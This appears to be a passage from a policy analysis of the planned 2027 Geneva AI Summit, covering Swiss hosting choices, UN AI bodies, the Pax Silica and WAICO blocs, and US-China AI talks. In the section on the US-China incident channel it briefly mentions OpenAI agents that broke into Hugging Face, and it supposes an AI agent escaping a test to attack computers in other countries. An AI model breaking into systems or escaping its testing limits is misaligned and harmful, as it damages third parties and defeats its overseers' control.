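On **hosting**, Velasco and colleagues want core countries to bid and vote two years in advance, with the summit moving between regions. Switzerland volunteered to host instead, but much of the intended benefit was achieved anyway. Switzerland declared its interest two years ahead, the United Arab Emirates is already preparing for 2028, and the series is moving from Asia to Europe and then to the Gulf.

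The proposed vote would probably have excluded Switzerland as a host. Only members of the core group could host, and the memo's provisional list of 16 members includes the Emirates, Spain and the Netherlands but not Switzerland. The memo also recommends neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend. A strict membership rule could therefore exclude some of the hosts its supporters would most like.

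The reform Switzerland has come closest to adopting concerns the **agenda**. Velasco and colleagues recommend that the past, present and next hosts plan together, a system known as a troika. Switzerland prepared its offer with India, and Parmelin has promised continuity between the two summits "and beyond". With the Emirates as a partner, all three members of a troika are in place. But they have not announced a joint agenda, and in October Parmelin said Switzerland was still exploring how to organise its cooperation with key partners.

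Switzerland has kept the cheapest form of **secretariat**, a team of its own officials under Gianotti. The memo favours a small unit that stays in place from one summit to the next. Switzerland could offer to host one in Geneva, which has long experience with such offices. But governments would have to agree to pay for it, and the US government dislikes new international bodies. Velasco and colleagues themselves think that political will matters more to the summit series than its structure does.

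For **participants**, they recommend two tracks. A core group of governments would negotiate on the most advanced AI, possibly with the leading companies as observers, while a wider group would discuss AI's benefits to the public. Switzerland's two priorities resemble these tracks, but it has not assigned them to different groups of countries. It has kept its freedom as host to invite whom it likes, and it intends to include civil society. That suits its aim of helping smaller states, most of which the two-track plan would put in the second track.

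Switzerland has also not followed the memo's central recommendation, to keep advanced AI as the main subject. No other forum concentrates on advanced AI, and the memo warned that a broader agenda would entangle the summits in general disputes over technology. The Swiss theme covers all AI, as the French and Indian themes did.

The summits have departed furthest from the proposal in their **frequency**. The gap between them has grown from six months after Bletchley Park to nine, twelve and now sixteen. At the rate of improvement estimated by the UN panel, the length of programming task that AI agents can complete would double two to four times between New Delhi and Geneva. The longer interval gives Switzerland time to prepare, and the organisers can use the results of the Global Dialogue, which meets in New York seven weeks before the summit. But the preparatory events in Switzerland do not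 replace the interim meetings proposed in the memo, where core governments would check progress on earlier promises.

Switzerland could organise such a check without a treaty, a secretariat or a vote. It could ask the companies that signed in Seoul, and the governments that signed there and in New Delhi, to report in Geneva on what they have done, then pass the record to the Emirates. Schneider has promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits, but the August plan includes no review of them. Trust Valley, a regional business network, has scheduled a day on 7 October 2027 to follow up the commitments made in Geneva, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It can keep attention on those commitments but cannot require governments or AI companies to report on them.

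## Is Geneva neutral ground?

Geneva is more open than neutral. Almost any government can speak at the UN bodies there, but Switzerland has its own interests in AI, and no agenda suits everyone. The United States and China used the city very differently in 2026 and held their most important talks with each other elsewhere.

People who call Geneva neutral may mean that Switzerland takes no side, that the organisations there admit every state, or that the agenda favours nobody. The evidence is good for open admission, mixed for Swiss neutrality and weak for an impartial agenda.

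### Does Switzerland take sides?

Swiss neutrality, which the European powers recognised in 1815, obliges Switzerland to stay out of wars between other states. It does not stop the country from imposing sanctions or competing for investment.

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia then said it no longer considered Switzerland neutral, and refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. But Russian diplomats kept attending UN meetings in Geneva, and in November 2026 they did more than anyone else to weaken the text on autonomous weapons. A government that distrusts Switzerland can still use the UN bodies in Geneva, because Switzerland does not write their rules.

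Rivals have also met in Geneva outside the UN framework. Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev there in 1985, Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin there in 2021, and American and Chinese negotiators agreed a tariff truce there in May 2025. They needed security, discretion and a city that belonged to neither side, and Swiss opinions on the issues hardly mattered.

Switzerland has more at stake in AI. Google employs about 5,000 people in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there. The Swiss government hopes the 2027 summit will attract more such investment. Switzerland is also exposed to decisions in Washington. In January 2025 the Biden administration left it off a list of 18 allies exempt from new limits on AI chips, which the Trump administration soon dropped. That August the United States put a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, then agreed in November to lower it to 15%. Switzerland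 has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014.

Switzerland therefore has good reasons not to offend either power. This makes it a convenient host, since both are likely to come, but poorly suited to confronting a government or company about a broken promise.

### Who can take part?

About 180 states have permanent missions in Geneva, and every UN member could attend the Global Dialogue. New York, where the Dialogue meets next, is less open because the United States controls who enters the country. In 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Mahmoud Abbas and other Palestinian officials.

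Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan cannot join ITU or WHO, both based in Geneva, because the UN recognises only the government in Beijing. A UN discussion of who controls computing power therefore leaves out the government with authority over the main chip factories. Taiwan does belong to the World Trade Organization, also in Geneva, as a separate customs territory.

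The technical agencies are the best practical reason to meet in Geneva. For example, an AI agent that books a hospital scan involves ITU's work on digital identity, WHO's guidance on medical AI and ISO's standard for managing AI, and the three organisations are a short bus ride apart. Geneva bodies can also agree on rules when the subject is narrow. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules meets in Geneva, and *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported.

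A small country with a mission in Geneva may still lack the staff to take part in AI talks there, because its few diplomats already cover trade, health, refugees and human rights. Its AI specialists usually work in a ministry at home, so they have to fly in and pay for some of the most expensive hotels in Europe. About 30 governments sent no delegation to the Global Dialogue.

The UN is also shrinking, and the loss of specialists in Geneva weakens the case for meeting there. In late 2025 Guterres proposed to cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15% and its posts by nearly a fifth. The General Assembly approved a somewhat larger budget than he proposed but accepted large job cuts. The plans moved some posts from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities such as Nairobi, and WHO was already losing almost a quarter of its staff.

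In June 2025 the Swiss government announced 269 million francs of support for International Geneva, about 45 times what it expects to spend on the AI summit. AI is one of the few subjects diplomats are holding more meetings about, so Switzerland has a reason to want those meetings in Geneva whether or not it is the best place for them.

### Whose agenda?

An open event gives an advantage to whoever sends the most people. At AI for Good in July 2026, Capelouto found a "massive delegation" of Chinese officials and executives. The leaders of the American frontier companies stayed away, as did the Trump administration's main voices on AI. Below the main stage, dozens of Chinese speakers addressed a meeting of the Group of Friends of Global Governance, an alliance that China had founded the year before. They told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help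 their countries' economies, with few people present to disagree.

Many of the officials were not convinced. Chinese firms had built Tanzania's fibre network, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and that China was catching up. He is developing a national system that start-ups can build with American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

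The American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta also sent people. The AI for Good Global Commission includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to Tanner and colleagues. The American government had left the case for American technology to its companies, which answer to shareholders. A minister in Geneva deciding between American and Chinese technology was hearing from salespeople on both sides, but the Chinese salespeople also had their government in the room.

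The formal agenda cannot please everyone. The governments' priority is capacity-building, and an agenda built around it suits China, which offers training and free models, and the many countries that want them. If the agenda were built around frontier safety, most of the questions would go to American companies.

India solved the problem in New Delhi by dropping the disputed subjects, and Switzerland seems to have started doing the same when it left international law out of its August priorities. But even an agenda that nobody objects to favours the companies and countries that already build frontier models, because they can carry on as before while everyone else loses an opportunity to ask them for something.

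### What the United States objects to

The Trump administration opposes UN control of AI, wherever the UN meets. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump repeated the point to other leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 and warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

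The administration's complaint about speed is reasonable, since a body with 193 members will struggle to keep up with a technology that changes every few months. The administration also has an interest in opposing a UN role, because the United States has only one vote in the General Assembly, where the other members heavily outvoted it on the Scientific Panel. But its complaint about control is mistaken, because the Global Dialogue has no power to tell companies what to do.

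The United States has been selective about its involvement in Geneva. It left WHO and sent only an adviser to the Dialogue, but it campaigned for posts at ITU. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties meet in Geneva, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. So the administration will work with a UN process when it chooses the task.

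### Pax Silica and WAICO

Both powers have gathered partners outside the UN. The table combines details from Tanner and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States, through the State Department | China |
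| Start | December 2025 | Founding agreement signed on 16 July 2026 |
| Members | 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 | 29 signatories, joined by at least five more on 31 July |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai |
| Main subject | Secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths | Skills, computing power and data for developing countries |
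| Help on offer | Three planned awards of $1 million to $50 million each | 5,000 training places over five years, announced by China at the same conference |

The WAICO agreement establishes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). A summary on the Chinese government website gov.cn adds that WAICO will promote international cooperation and "global governance on AI", and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its members are to work by "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Almost any international body could adopt these aims, so governments will learn more from WAICO's first programme of work, which will show which activities it can fund.

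The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Cuba and reportedly Brazil, but no major Western democracy. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

China says it supports the UN, and it voted for the Scientific Panel. Guterres attended the WAICO ceremony. Graylin describes two readings of WAICO. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO could work with the Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed, since both would offer much the same help. Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about what WAICO will do. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status in WAICO instead of boycotting it.

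Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China is more doubtful. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, she calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful. She accepts that the offer is more attractive this time, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they had no part in writing. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was mainly for show. The small number of training places supports these doubts, since 5,000 over five years is only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

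Pax Silica has a similar weakness. Several participants in the same discussion wondered what it offers, since it has no public framework or roadmap. Its first practical project is a system for certifying and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. After Washington held back one of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer, many members most want a promise that they will keep access to American frontier models, but the grants do not include that promise.

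The two groups are not yet rival blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. El Salvador joined Pax Silica about ten days before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Governments like these want what each power offers, and Geneva lets them keep talking to both. If Washington or Beijing demanded exclusive loyalty, a forum open to everyone would become more valuable to small countries and harder to run.

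### Europe, the G7 and the developing countries

The EU argues for independent science and human rights at the UN, but it is also hedging. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and that summer it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. It can defend international rules in Geneva while securing its chip supply through Washington, but its position on regulation is a little less convincing than it was a year ago.

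The G7 leaders met from 15 to 17 June at Évian, on the French shore of Lake Geneva. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch, where they discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders. Companies had only a short, shared slot at the Global Dialogue three weeks later, so an executive with limited time for diplomacy would sensibly choose Évian.

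The summit's clearest result on AI concerned children. The leaders called for:

- AI systems suited to the user's age, for example chatbots that speak differently to a child;
- coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse;
- compatible rules across advanced economies in place of separate national ones.

The G7 leaders also discussed supply chains and sharing information about AI incidents, with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt taking part as partners. But their texts dropped any mention of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report how they manage risk, which officials had updated only a month before. The process is the G7's main work on frontier AI, and the leaders left it out even though the G7 has fewer members than the UN and better access to the companies.

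The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, wants computing power, training and a say in decisions. The UN has begun to respond. Guterres said in July that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, according to Graylin. The bloc's members can get similar help from China or the United States, so the UN has to offer something those two countries do not. Its main advantage is that no single supplier controls it, but this will matter little until donors put money into the fund.

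### The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides came with different expectations of the agenda. Meeting in a neutral city did not make up for poor preparation, and the Biden administration did not hold a second round.

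Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side was vaguer. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (groups such as terrorists and criminals).

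The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Having the same officials handle both subjects makes meetings easier to arrange, but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the AI talks.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold another round of talks on AI's risks and benefits in November and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but it found no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides would use the new term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used "artificial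 intelligence".

The incident channel is the most useful part of the deal, but also the least finished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show why these details matter. If a similar attack hit a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would want to know at once whether a government or a runaway test was responsible, and the channel would help only if someone in Washington had a duty to respond and knew the answer.

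In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next round, in Shenzhen, would cover the exchange of testing methods and a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published results from the round.

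Bessent announced one agreement after the leaders' meeting, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks out and attacks a single tank on its own would violate the first version but could be allowed under the second. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

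Bessent spoke on Friday 20 November, and that night delegates in Geneva weakened their text on autonomous weapons. The two leaders' understanding did not help the diplomats trying to write the same principle into law.

### Does the channel make Geneva less relevant?

Trump and Xi did not need neutral ground in 2026, because they were willing to visit each other's countries. They met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned to meet again in Miami in December. They can also settle in an hour what would take the UN months, if they want to.

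R. David Edelman, a former American official, expects talks between the United States and China to stay at the forefront of global discussions on AI, because the two countries have the most to gain and to lose. He has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and security with Chinese experts, and says the two sides have shared interests but do not trust each other. He also thinks international organisations will find it even harder than governments to keep pace.

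But an alert from the United States to China does not reach Kenya or Switzerland, though an AI agent that escapes a test could attack computers in either country. The American and Chinese governments may also agree on arrangements that suit only themselves.

The Cold War suggests how a bilateral deal could become a wider one. American and Soviet officials signed their hotline agreement in Geneva in 1963. Four years later, the two governments submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee there. Other countries then used the committee to negotiate changes, although it had not brought about the superpowers' agreement.

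AI is a harder case. In the 1960s both superpowers wanted a treaty that would bind others, while Trump opposes global rules on AI. The United States and China also disagree about how far the technology should spread. Bessent wants to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals, while Xi promoted open-source AI in his July speech in Shanghai. Nobody can keep a model from criminals once its weights are free to download. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on its most advanced models, which could narrow the gap. Developing countries that depend on free Chinese models would then lose out, and they could object in Geneva.

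The two governments may also mean different things by safety. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Chinese regulators care mainly about controlling information, so proposals about losing control of AI would make little progress there. He thinks joint work against cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons has better prospects. Yet Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's collection that Xi's speech contained his first known warning about loss of control of AI specifically, though she is not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. One speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, but it makes the subject easier for Chinese officials to discuss.

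### Should the UN coordinate, or govern?

One participant in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing bodies rather than creating new frameworks. This is close to what Switzerland wants, and it has considerable advantages. It costs little, which suits the UN as it cuts a fifth of its posts. It leaves medical software to people who understand medicine. It also gives the United States less to oppose, because it creates no new authority.

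Coordination only works where some body already has authority. Medical regulators, vehicle inspectors and labour ministries have it, but no body has authority over both the American and the Chinese developers of frontier models. China is outside the network of testing institutes, the Seoul commitments are voluntary, and the EU cannot inspect a model that a company keeps for its own use in California or Hangzhou.

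Some people therefore want a new institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is based in Vienna and inspects nuclear sites. Edelman heard the idea in the corridors of a UN conference in Geneva in June. In Shanghai, Graylin heard support for a narrower idea, an international safety-testing standard that might be linked to the UN. Several of his Chinese contacts raised it unprompted.

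The comparison with nuclear inspection has limits. Uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, while a thief can copy a model in minutes. Private companies build AI, and Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on it. But the largest computing clusters are hard to hide, and nine-tenths of their capacity is in the United States and China. Inspectors could cover most frontier training with access to those two countries, but they would need the consent of both governments, which a vote in the General Assembly cannot provide.

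The critics are right that coordination leaves frontier AI ungoverned. But the new authority they propose is not feasible for now, because the United States would not join, and without it the authority would not cover most of the leading developers. Modest technical work is therefore the best option.

Graylin describes a proposal along these lines from a session in Shanghai. It is based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and safe distances while remaining enemies. For AI, governments would keep their own laws but share a list of incident types, a format for reporting them and a threshold for raising the alarm. They could also recognise one another's tests. When something went wrong, officials in different countries would understand a message the same way, though the agreement would not stop a company from training a dangerous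 model.

The list overlaps with what Bessent said the two governments would discuss in Shenzhen. If they agree on even a few definitions, other countries could adopt them, and the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027 would be a convenient place to do so. Switzerland is hosting the summit, not the UN, so the United States could bring the definitions there without accepting that the UN governs AI.
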